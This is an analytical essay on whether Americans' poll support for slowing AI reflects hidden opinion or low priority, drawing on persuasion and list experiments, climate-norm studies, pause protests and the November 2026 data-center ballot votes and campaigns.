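Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston's team did their main fieldwork in 2024, and the test of 18 messages took place in October 2025. All of these studies predate the AI security incidents of 2026. A warning that sounded far-fetched in a 2024 experiment might be easier to believe now.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that by May AI was still not among Americans' 20 most important issues, although in January it had been gaining importance faster than any other issue.

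The political argument in Battiston's paper has held up less well than the experiment. Battiston and colleagues suggested that parties avoided AI because most people held moderate views about it, which left little to gain from an extreme position. But an earlier study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2024), found that many people saw AI as a threat to consumers and workers, and that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines. People who held these beliefs preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. The votes against data centers in November 2026 fit that conclusion better than Battiston's argument, to the extent that they were about AI at all.

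### Getting people who already agree to act

Two newer experiments measured action more thoroughly, though they were not designed to study a campaign against fast AI development. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, each of whom talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform or child poverty. The others talked to it about something neutral. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition and clicked to sign.

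The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Both effects are several times the 3% who signed anything in Battiston's experiment. The gap suggests that a petition about AI would attract more signatures if campaigners asked for them directly and gave people the link at once. It doesn't measure how much less people care about AI, because the subjects and countries were different and the British participants could sign straight after the conversation.

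The researchers also compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase their support for a petition but the least effective at getting them to sign it, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods added 23.7. The researchers found almost no relationship between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. With only eight methods, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but they found the same pattern across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment.

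Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to an old distinction in politics between persuading people and mobilizing them.

Most adults already say that AI is moving too fast, so a campaign to slow it has many potential supporters to mobilize and less need to persuade people. The experiments on AI have mostly tested persuasion, and their failure to produce action may be weak evidence of what would happen if an organization asked people who already agree to do something specific. This is encouraging for campaigners, but the participants were paid for their time, and unpaid people may close the chat window. Attending a town meeting also takes an evening, much longer than the minute needed to sign a petition.

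The British design could also help separate the explanations for inaction if researchers used it with a petition to slow AI. They could tell some participants, chosen at random, that anyone could see their names, and others that only the organizers could. A much lower signing rate in the first group would suggest that people were afraid to be seen signing, especially if a petition on a less sensitive subject showed no gap. Other participants could first read about a similar campaign that had won. If they signed more often than the rest, doubt about whether action works had probably been holding some people back.

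## Tests for hidden opinion and for mistaken beliefs about others

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast usually do so where nobody they know can hear. Their answers are close to what Kuran calls private preferences, so his account is consistent with majority support in polls and silence in public. But low priority would produce the same pattern. To show that many people are hiding their opinion, researchers would have to find that people suffer consequences for criticizing AI openly, that they answer differently when others can trace the answer to them, and that they underestimate how many others agree.

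Researchers have measured all of this on other subjects and some of it on the use of AI, but very little of it on support for slowing AI.

### How a list experiment works

Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups. People in one group read four statements, such as "I trust my local newspaper" and "parking costs too much", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group does the same with those four statements and a fifth, "AI should be slowed". If the average count is 2.4 with four statements and 3.0 with five, about 60% of people agree that AI should be slowed. Because the groups were divided at random, they should agree with the four shared statements equally often, so the extra 0.6 must come from the fifth.

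A respondent who reports agreeing with three statements doesn't reveal whether the one about AI is among them, but one who reports agreeing with all five does reveal her view. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used lists to look for concealed prejudice, explains that many people will agree with every ordinary statement if there are too few, and that people lose count if there are too many. The researchers also made some of the ordinary statements political so that the ones they were studying would not stand out.

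According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), the method relies on people reporting their count honestly and on the sensitive statement not changing how they respond to the others. A statement about slowing AI might change those responses if it appeared beside one about trusting technology companies.

Privacy comes at the cost of precision. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, meaning that they typically fall about one statement from the average, the margin of error on the difference is

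1.96 × √(1²/1000 + 1²/1000) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 percentage points. The 60% in the example could really be anything from 51% to 69%. A direct question put to 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points. So if 64% said directly that AI should slow down and the list suggested 69%, chance could easily explain the gap. Cutting the list's margin to 3 points would take roughly 8,500 people in each group.

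A double list experiment, the design used in the study of transgender workers, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Everyone answers two lists, and half see the sensitive statement in the first list while half see it in the second, so each person contributes to both sides of the comparison. With 2,000 people, the margin of error falls to about 6 points if their answers to the two lists are unrelated. The researchers found that people had misreported their attitudes even when answering direct questions in private, and expected more misreporting in surveys that offer less privacy. An anonymous poll answer therefore only approximates a private preference.

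In 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list experiment to look for hidden opposition to Russia's war against Ukraine. About 68% of respondents said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list experiment's estimate was about 53%. Russians could go to prison for criticizing the war. Americans face far less risk for criticizing AI, so any gap between their stated and private views is probably smaller and would need a bigger survey to detect.

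Nobody appears to have run the most direct tests of whether support for slowing AI is hidden. No list experiment seems to have asked people about slowing or regulating AI. *Hidden Topics* does not count because its respondents are language models. Researchers also do not seem to have asked people about the pace of AI after telling a random half of them that an employer or colleagues would see the answer.

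Such a test might not give a clear result. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this bias, warns that techniques meant to encourage honesty can confuse people or make a subject seem more sensitive. For example, someone who has never thought of AI as an awkward topic might wonder why a survey was taking such care to keep her opinion private.

### Talking to an interviewer or filling in a form

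A cruder approach is to compare polls conducted by an interviewer with polls that people complete alone. More people should express caution about AI to an interviewer if they think it is the respectable answer, and fewer should if they find it embarrassing.

In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 746 of the 1,001 registered voters spoke to live interviewers by telephone, and the other 255 answered online after receiving a text message. Eight in ten chose careful development over staying ahead of China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Harris normally polls online. Staying ahead of China is a more attractive alternative than the one in the Harris question, which involved errors, so one might have expected Fox to find less support for caution, but it found slightly more. A wish to sound responsible on the telephone could explain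 this, but so could chance or the difference between registered voters and adults in general.

Polls on regulation differ more. Quinnipiac, which normally uses live telephone interviewers, found in March 2026 that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose panel members mostly answer online, found that 65% thought it had done "too little". Only Annenberg offered a middle answer, which probably explains most of the 9-point gap.

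In 2014, Pew Research Center made a proper comparison by randomly assigning about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same 60 questions either by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 points on average. An effect of that size could exist for AI but go unnoticed in the polls above, because their questions and samples also differ.

This effect is too small to create the majority, though, since taking 5.5 points off AP-NORC's 64% would still leave more than half of adults saying "too fast". Most people in the AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov polls on the pace of AI also answered online, so few had an interviewer to impress.

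Nor can the comparison show what someone like Ellen would say at work, since an interviewer has no say in her promotion.

### Which way the pressure runs

Research on social pressure around AI mostly concerns people who use it, and they tend to be the ones embarrassed. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that AI can make people more productive but that others think less of them for using it. Reif and colleagues' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three studies. Employees expected to be seen as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than another source, and other people did judge them that way. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your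 Colleagues You Use AI?*, the penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use entirely.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured the hiding in a real job. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results, and 30% of the freelancers would be offered the task again at double the pay. Some knew that the specialist would see only how accurate they were. Others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

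Freelancers switched in 30.5% of cases when their use of AI was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less often even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time. Their worry about being judged for using AI seems to have been justified. When returning freelancers rated one another, with money depending on picking accurate partners, they marked a person down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

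The gap between private and visible conduct was only 4.3 points, which a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss. Nobody has made this comparison for opinions about slowing AI.

Other studies have found the same penalty. In an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed AI had helped with the code, though the code was identical. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that 1,030 participants found family doctors less warm and less competent if they advertised using AI. Younger participants reacted more strongly. However, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports far less criticism of people who used AI for practical work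 such as coding or scheduling than of those who used it for tasks with a social meaning.

Someone who thinks a colleague is lazy for using a chatbot does not necessarily want AI companies to slow down. A manager could mark down an engineer for relying on AI and also believe that the United States must build it as fast as possible. The penalty may have more to do with effort than with AI, as it would for a student who copied a friend's homework. It therefore does not show that AI's supporters hide their views while its critics can speak safely. If supporters were hiding their views, polls might overstate caution.

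The interviewer in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that workers might also exaggerate their use of AI, because most employers now want them to use it, and the economist Alex Imas agreed that context matters. Ellen works for a firm that wants its staff to use AI. She might hide her reliance on the new software from her colleagues and her support for slowing AI from her manager, because they would think less of her. Studies of colleagues' disapproval provide evidence only about whether she hides her use of AI. Staff at AI companies may have stronger reasons than Ellen to keep quiet about wanting AI slowed, but they are a small part of the public.

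The evidence on social pressure is weak. It gives some reason to doubt that ordinary Americans are afraid to criticize AI, and no reason to think that most of them secretly want AI to develop faster.

### What climate polls show about guessing other people's views

Kuran's account also depends on people misjudging how many others agree with them. Climate policy is the best-studied case. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of the country supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with national polls that described the policies in the same words. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. For a tax on fossil fuel companies that returned the money to taxpayers, actual support was 67%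 and the average guess was 37%.

Between 79% and 88% of people underestimated support for the policies, depending on the question. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats also thought the policies lacked majority support. People were no better at estimating support in their own state than in the country as a whole.

Some of this error comes from the way people guess. Many answers clustered around 50% and 25%, which are natural guesses for someone with no idea, and people tend to underestimate any large share. Someone who says 50% because she doesn't know will count as underestimating support for a policy that 66% favor. But guessing alone would pull the average towards 50%, and the average was 37%, so Americans do seem to have believed that most people disagreed with these policies.

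Sparkman and colleagues found that people guessed public support was lower if they opposed the policies themselves, lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news. They also cite research showing that beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed recently and the law has not. Those conditions fit AI fairly well, which is a reason to suspect that people underestimate support for slowing it.

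More recent figures are harder to interpret. Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* describes the 2025 World Risk Poll, which covered 140 countries and asked for the first time what people thought others believed. In high-income countries, 49% of adults called climate change a very serious threat, but only 20% thought that others in their country took it as seriously. In the United States, the figures were 51% and 10%. The overall gap was at most 5 points in each of the three poorer groups of countries, though Argentina, an upper-middle-income country, had one of the ten largest gaps.

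Unlike Sparkman's gaps, these don't measure how wrong people were about others' views. The American 10% is the share who thought that *most* others saw a very serious threat. Since only 51% did see one, a person who guessed 48% would have been almost right but would still have said no. If everyone in the high-income countries had known the true figure of 49%, nobody would have said that most people agreed, and the gap would have been 49 points rather than 29. The poll shows that few Americans think most of their compatriots are very worried, but it can't show how far off their estimates are.

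A European study suggests that people may correctly judge whether others support a policy but underestimate how strongly they support it. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* reports a survey of 7,191 people about their own support for the European Union's climate goals and their estimates of other people's support. For the less ambitious goals, 70% were in favour, with 42% choosing "support" and 28% "completely support". The same share, 70%, thought others were in favour, but 61% chose "support" and only 9% "completely support". On a five-point scale, people's own support averaged 3.83 and their estimate of others' support averaged 3.68.

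People may judge how strongly others feel by what they do. Someone whose neighbours never mention the climate could reasonably infer that they care little about it, and might be right, even if all of them would support a carbon tax in a poll. Low priority can therefore cause pluralistic ignorance, so if researchers found that Americans greatly underestimate how many others want AI slowed, they would still need to find out why.

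### The missing question about AI

Researchers don't seem to have asked Americans to guess how many others think AI is moving too fast, though they could add this question to an existing poll. Instead, they have asked people to guess how much others use AI. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, 79% of AI specialists thought consumers used AI several times a day, whereas 27% of consumers did. In a planned experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, researchers will show people how much their peers use generative AI and test whether their attitudes change.

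The closest evidence on opinions comes from Battiston's experiment, where people expected the petitions critical of AI to be more popular than the optimistic one. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a related question about what people expected to happen. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but half expected companies to build AI as capable as human experts with minimal safeguards. Supporters who expected this may have thought that the public disagreed with them, or that it agreed but would be ignored, as Theusch, the truck driver, might.

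Even a large gap between people's own answers and their guesses about others would not show whether they misjudge others or misreport themselves. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Ling, Kale and Imas, asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. The students said that their peers used it significantly more than they themselves did. The researchers suspect that students were ashamed to admit their own use. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to see them as unable to do the work.

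Sparkman's team also compared what people said about themselves with what they said about others. They trusted people's answers about themselves and treated the guesses about others as mistaken, whereas Ling and colleagues suspected people's answers about themselves and gave more credit to the guesses. Either team could be wrong. Students may overestimate how much their friends use AI, as they have long overestimated how much others like to drink.

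Suppose a poll finds that 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast, but that they think only 45% of others would say so. They may be underestimating one another, or some of the 64% may have been trying to sound responsible, and the guess of 45% may be closer to what Americans privately think. Kuran's account of a hidden majority would fit only the first possibility. A large list experiment could distinguish between the two, because it would show whether the share stays near 64% when nobody can tell who gave which answer.

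### Telling people that others agree

If mistaken beliefs about others keep people quiet, correcting those beliefs should lead some people to speak or act. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,653 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and India. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then showed a random half of the participants the true figure for their country.

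Among people who believed in human-caused climate change, seeing the true figure made hardly any difference. Their willingness to express their opinion to strangers rose by 0.05 standard deviations. If 50% of people who had not seen the figure were willing to speak, about 52% of those who had seen it would be. The credible interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the real effect may have been zero. The researchers found strong evidence that the information did not affect people's willingness to change how they lived, their support for government action or their belief that their country's citizens could make a difference together.

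Participants might have ignored or disbelieved the figure. To check, the researchers repeated the test on 219 people in Brazil and asked them to estimate the figure again afterwards. Those who had seen the true figure gave estimates about 11 points higher than those who had not. So the message seems to have corrected their beliefs, at least partly, while having little other effect. This is roughly what one would expect if people had been quiet because the subject seldom came up or because they saw nothing useful to do. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were held back mainly by fear of being alone in their view.

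Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found larger effects in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. Americans who thought climate-friendly norms were common gave more to climate causes, and correcting people who underestimated those norms raised both their donations and their support for climate policy. One possible reason is that hearing that other people think one *ought* to act is a stronger prompt than hearing that they share one's view of the science. If that is right, "most Americans think AI is moving too fast" may be a weak campaign message, since it includes nothing about what anyone should do.

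Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, call the evidence on correcting mistaken beliefs about others' views mixed and say that corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large. Worldwide, 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think that only 43% would. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable gap for AI. Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, tested three messages about other people's climate views and habits on 16,089 people in 42 countries. They expected the messages to work better in countries that enforce social norms strictly, such as India and Singapore, but did not consistently find this. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another,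 even when the two seem equally conformist.

A correction had much more effect in a Saudi experiment that the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott published in 2020. They gathered married men in Riyadh in groups from the same neighbourhood. Most of the men privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many of the others in their group agreed. After the researchers told a random half of the men the true share, 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

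The Saudi men had something to lose if their neighbours disapproved, and the researchers told them what those same neighbours thought. Geiger's participants learned the views of millions of strangers, most of whom would never know or care what they said about the climate. If Ellen reads in a newspaper that 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, she too is learning about strangers. She might respond quite differently to learning that 13 of the 20 people in her own department agree with her, but no published experiment seems to have tested the effect of telling people how many of their colleagues share their view of AI.

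## What people have done: protests, campaigns and the votes of November 2026

Protests and elections show how many people will spend time on a cause or put their names to it. Few people have done either to demand a pause in AI development. Many more have campaigned to keep data centers out of their towns, and in November 2026 they won nearly every local vote on the issue.

### Marches for a pause

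PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants companies to stop developing more advanced models for now. A protest it held in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In February 2026 it marched through London with a new British group, Pull the Plug, with about 300 people at the march's peak. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including people at a discussion after the march. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds joined another march in November. The Russian state news agency TASS put attendance at about 1,000 for what was probably the same event.

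In San Francisco, a group called Stop the AI Race marched past company offices in March 2026. Its leader, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 people and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Reported turnout for the group's march on Saturday 11 July varies. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

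The city's autumn protests were smaller. About two dozen people gathered outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, Irreplaceable, an organization that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched in August, held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters (2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). If all 50 sites had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

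Both autumn protests took place on working days, which probably kept some people away. But the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace in September, so wanting a slowdown had rarely been more respectable. If fear of looking eccentric had kept many people in San Francisco at home in July, some of them should have felt freer to come in the autumn.

The marches are also tiny compared with the number of people who tell pollsters they support a pause. Public First found in September that about half of British adults favoured a pause, which would be roughly 27 million people. If 1,000 of them marched in November, about one in 27,000 supporters took part.

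Even the marchers didn't all want the same thing. Stop the AI Race asks the head of each major AI company to promise a pause if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Tom could support that if his preference depends on what China does. In London, Transformer's reporter met illustrators who were angry about AI companies copying their work, and many people worried about data centers and water. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". That may be true of most of them, but a copyright law could satisfy an illustrator without slowing AI.

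### From one Wisconsin city to 41 contests

On 7 April 2026, Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, held the first American referendum to restrict data centers. *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that a residents' group collected 1,000 signatures to put the measure on the ballot, and 66% voted for it. The measure requires voters' approval for tax-financing districts worth more than $10 million, a form of public financial support that data center developers use. Its backers said it could be a blueprint for opponents around the country, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026).

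In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers. The magazine Governing reports that the developer of a proposed site had already withdrawn in March and that nobody formally opposed the measure. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents challenged the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data center. They needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans by November.

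Olson's point about small groups fits these campaigns well. In Wilmington, each valid signature was almost a thousandth of the number the campaign needed, so a resident had good reason to think hers might matter. A person who joins a national campaign to slow AI has much less reason to think that joining might matter.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests over data centers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. It had also won all six local votes earlier in the year. The table sorts the November contests by what voters decided.

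| Result | Ohio | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive or opposing measures approved** | **15** | **12** | **27** |
| Full bans | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large sites only | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Supportive measures rejected** | **6** | **7** | **13** |
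| Non-binding statements of support | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Permission or terms for particular sites | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Restrictive measure rejected** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio and that the restrictions varied widely. It is right that they varied, since National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several measures apply only to sites above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of power, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is much too strong, because Ballotpedia counted bans of any kind in only five of the ten states.

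Cato's first point is slightly wrong, since Ohio held 21 contests in all and voters approved restrictions in 15 of them. Opponents of data centers also won 19 of the 20 contests outside Ohio, so Ohio's large share of the contests does not explain the result.

There are better reasons to discount the 40 victories. Nine were non-binding, and four concerned neighbouring parcels of land for the same project in Wilmington. The towns were also far from a random sample, because a vote usually took place where a developer had proposed a site or residents had organized against one. The victories may also stop less construction than their number suggests. Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

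### Is a vote against a data center a vote to slow AI?

The organizers of these votes mostly talked about local problems. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* attributes the signature drives to worries about electricity prices, water, noise and air pollution. Residents in several Ohio communities told WVXU that they were already making hard financial choices and feared what they would have to give up if their bills kept rising. Others complained that officials had kept projects secret.

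Some of the measures apply to other developments as well as data centers. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. A large factory could meet one of those thresholds, and a voter who is enthusiastic about AI could support the rule.

However, CBS News found a link between expecting harm from AI and opposing a local data center. Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centers, but residents might also have first opposed one because of their electricity bills and come to dislike AI during the fight, or they might distrust large technology companies and object to both.

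A rough calculation suggests that fear of AI does not explain all of the opposition to data centers. About three-quarters of voters opposed a new data center in their community, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. The Cato Institute reports that 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. If the national figure was 58%, and all of those voters opposed a local data center, then 17 of every 75 opponents, or more than a fifth, did not think AI would hurt society. The real share is probably higher, because some people who fear AI would still accept a data center for the tax revenue.

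Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who found AI at the bottom of voters' reasons, heard less practical objections in his focus groups. Participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", Mills reports. When he explained that data centers help run GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. They may not have had an opinion about how fast companies should train new models, but someone who sees no use for more computing power would probably not miss much if AI developed more slowly.

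So a vote against a data center is mainly about local costs, though dislike of AI makes people more likely to cast it. Such a vote is weak evidence that the voter wants AI itself to slow down. Few opponents in the August survey gave distrust of AI as their reason.

The votes could slow AI even if few voters meant them to. If enough places refuse data centers, companies will have to build more slowly or pay more. But they may build elsewhere. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, quoted by KSL, expects new state rules to split the country into areas open to data centers and areas without them. Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

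### Candidates who ran against data centers

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, KSL reports, citing the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one.

In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after accusing him of welcoming data centers too eagerly. She said she would block a permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or residents had not had a say. Another Texas Democrat, Clayton Tucker, won the race for agriculture commissioner and credited his promise to fight data centers. He said ranchers everywhere were worried about water.

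In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted. Brown ran advertisements accusing Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In a memo, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", Truthout reports. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline" and unseated Senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5 million from AI donors.

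These races show that candidates thought the issue would help them, but it is harder to show that it did. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were, you would expect about 12 boosters in any 15 chosen at random. The Senate figures are even weaker evidence. Newsweek says that 60% of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but it counts only two (40%) and seems to reach 60% by adding Graham because of her donors.

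The national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for most of these defeats. Bonatesta reports that Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had increased theirs in none. A swing that wide must have had a national cause, and data centers ranked below several other issues in the exit poll.

Comparing states also gives little sign that the campaigns made the issue more important to voters. The share who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor was 55% in Ohio and 57% in Texas, where candidates had talked about them constantly, compared with 56% nationally. But voters elsewhere may have seen similar advertisements, so the comparison could miss an effect that was the same everywhere.

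Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". He said data centers gave Democrats an example of both, because voters saw developers get tax breaks while their own bills went up. If he is right, data centers made an existing argument more persuasive and would have achieved much less without that argument. The swing can't explain the local ballots in the same way, because a restriction that wins 80% of the vote needs many Republican votes. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek's webinar that he saw little difference between the parties in those votes.

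The AI industry's money does not seem to have helped it much. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn spending into victories. Leading the Future's affiliated groups supported candidates in both parties. Their win-loss record would be a poor measure of influence, because donors can win often by backing safe candidates and lose often by spending in close races during a landslide.

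Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on anti-data-center advertisements, according to Newsweek, more than the $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch. By Olson's reasoning, the industry should have outspent its critics. Democrats could overcome the free-rider problem because winning seats was a benefit they would not have to share with everyone who dislikes data centers, so they will probably lose interest if the subject stops winning elections.

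### Nothing hidden came to light

Polls taken beforehand found widespread opposition to data centers, which they should have missed if people had been concealing it. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Gallup's senior editor, Jeffrey Jones, wrote that the intensity of the opposition made local activism and lawsuits likely. In August, a poll for the news site Heatmap put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic.

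The local votes are also a good test of whether people hide their views, because the ballots were secret. In WVXU's list of unofficial results for all 21 Ohio contests, the side opposing data centers won between 53% and 87% of the vote, with a median of 77%. That median is only slightly above the 70% to 75% who had told pollsters they opposed data centers. People in towns with a proposed site probably felt more strongly than people elsewhere, which could easily explain the difference.

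Opponents had also made their views public. Truthout reports that thousands testified at local government meetings. Petitioners gave their names to officials, who checked them. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners in contests outside Ballotpedia's 41, with at least 70% voting for each recall. Voters in Urbana recalled their mayor.

Low salience explains the episode better, though one of its predictions seems to have failed. Technology or energy should have risen among people's concerns before the votes, but neither got above 1% in Gallup's open question. This may be because data centers became important in a few hundred places that contribute very few people to a national sample. It may also be that people could vote on data centers without ranking them higher among their concerns, because a local measure didn't make people like Denise choose between data centers and rent.

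People also became more confident that their campaigning could work. Barry Blankenship began organizing in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home, and 80% of voters there approved a ban on large data centers. "We can beat money and we can beat big tech," he told WVXU. A statewide coalition called Conserve Ohio had helped more than a dozen communities write their measures. It now plans to expand to other communities and is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against large data centers. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) links to a Newsweek report that more cities moved towards bans after the election. Three more local measures were due for a vote in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

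Towns that copy one another in this way can produce a cascade even if nobody in them had hidden a view.

### Politicians who changed position

Politicians provide the best case for a cascade of the kind Kuran describes. In 2025 Governor Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", but late in the 2026 campaign he tried to limit data centers. Mills reports that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania also became more skeptical as the election approached. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, at first opposed any moratorium. His Republican opponent attacked him for this, and Crowley came to support one.

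As more politicians turned against data centers, it became safer for others to do the same and riskier not to. The Republican memo about Husted had warned that if he lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". The recalls in Piqua and Urbana were a similar warning to local officials. With most results in, 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stricter rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to a count by the project Data Center Watch, reported by KSL.

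The public record can't show whether these politicians had privately disliked data centers for years and hid it for fear of losing donors or investment, as someone who believes in hidden opposition could say. Crowley may have had private doubts all along, or he may have changed his mind. He may also still think a moratorium is a bad idea and support it because voters do. In that case he is falsifying his preference now, and the cascade has led him to hide support for data centers rather than reveal opposition to them.

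The candidates may have shifted independently rather than in a cascade, each reading the same polls and drawing the same conclusion. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, took Abbott's and Shapiro's shifts as signs of growing public resistance, although he said he had not seen their internal polling. Researchers could test this by looking at officials in places where local opinion hadn't changed. If those officials also switched soon after a colleague lost an election, they were probably reacting to that loss.

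Neither possibility implies that politicians now want AI to develop more slowly. Crowley's proposals include requiring developers to disclose their water and energy use and protecting other customers from their electricity costs. A data center could meet these conditions and still be used to train the most powerful model in the world.

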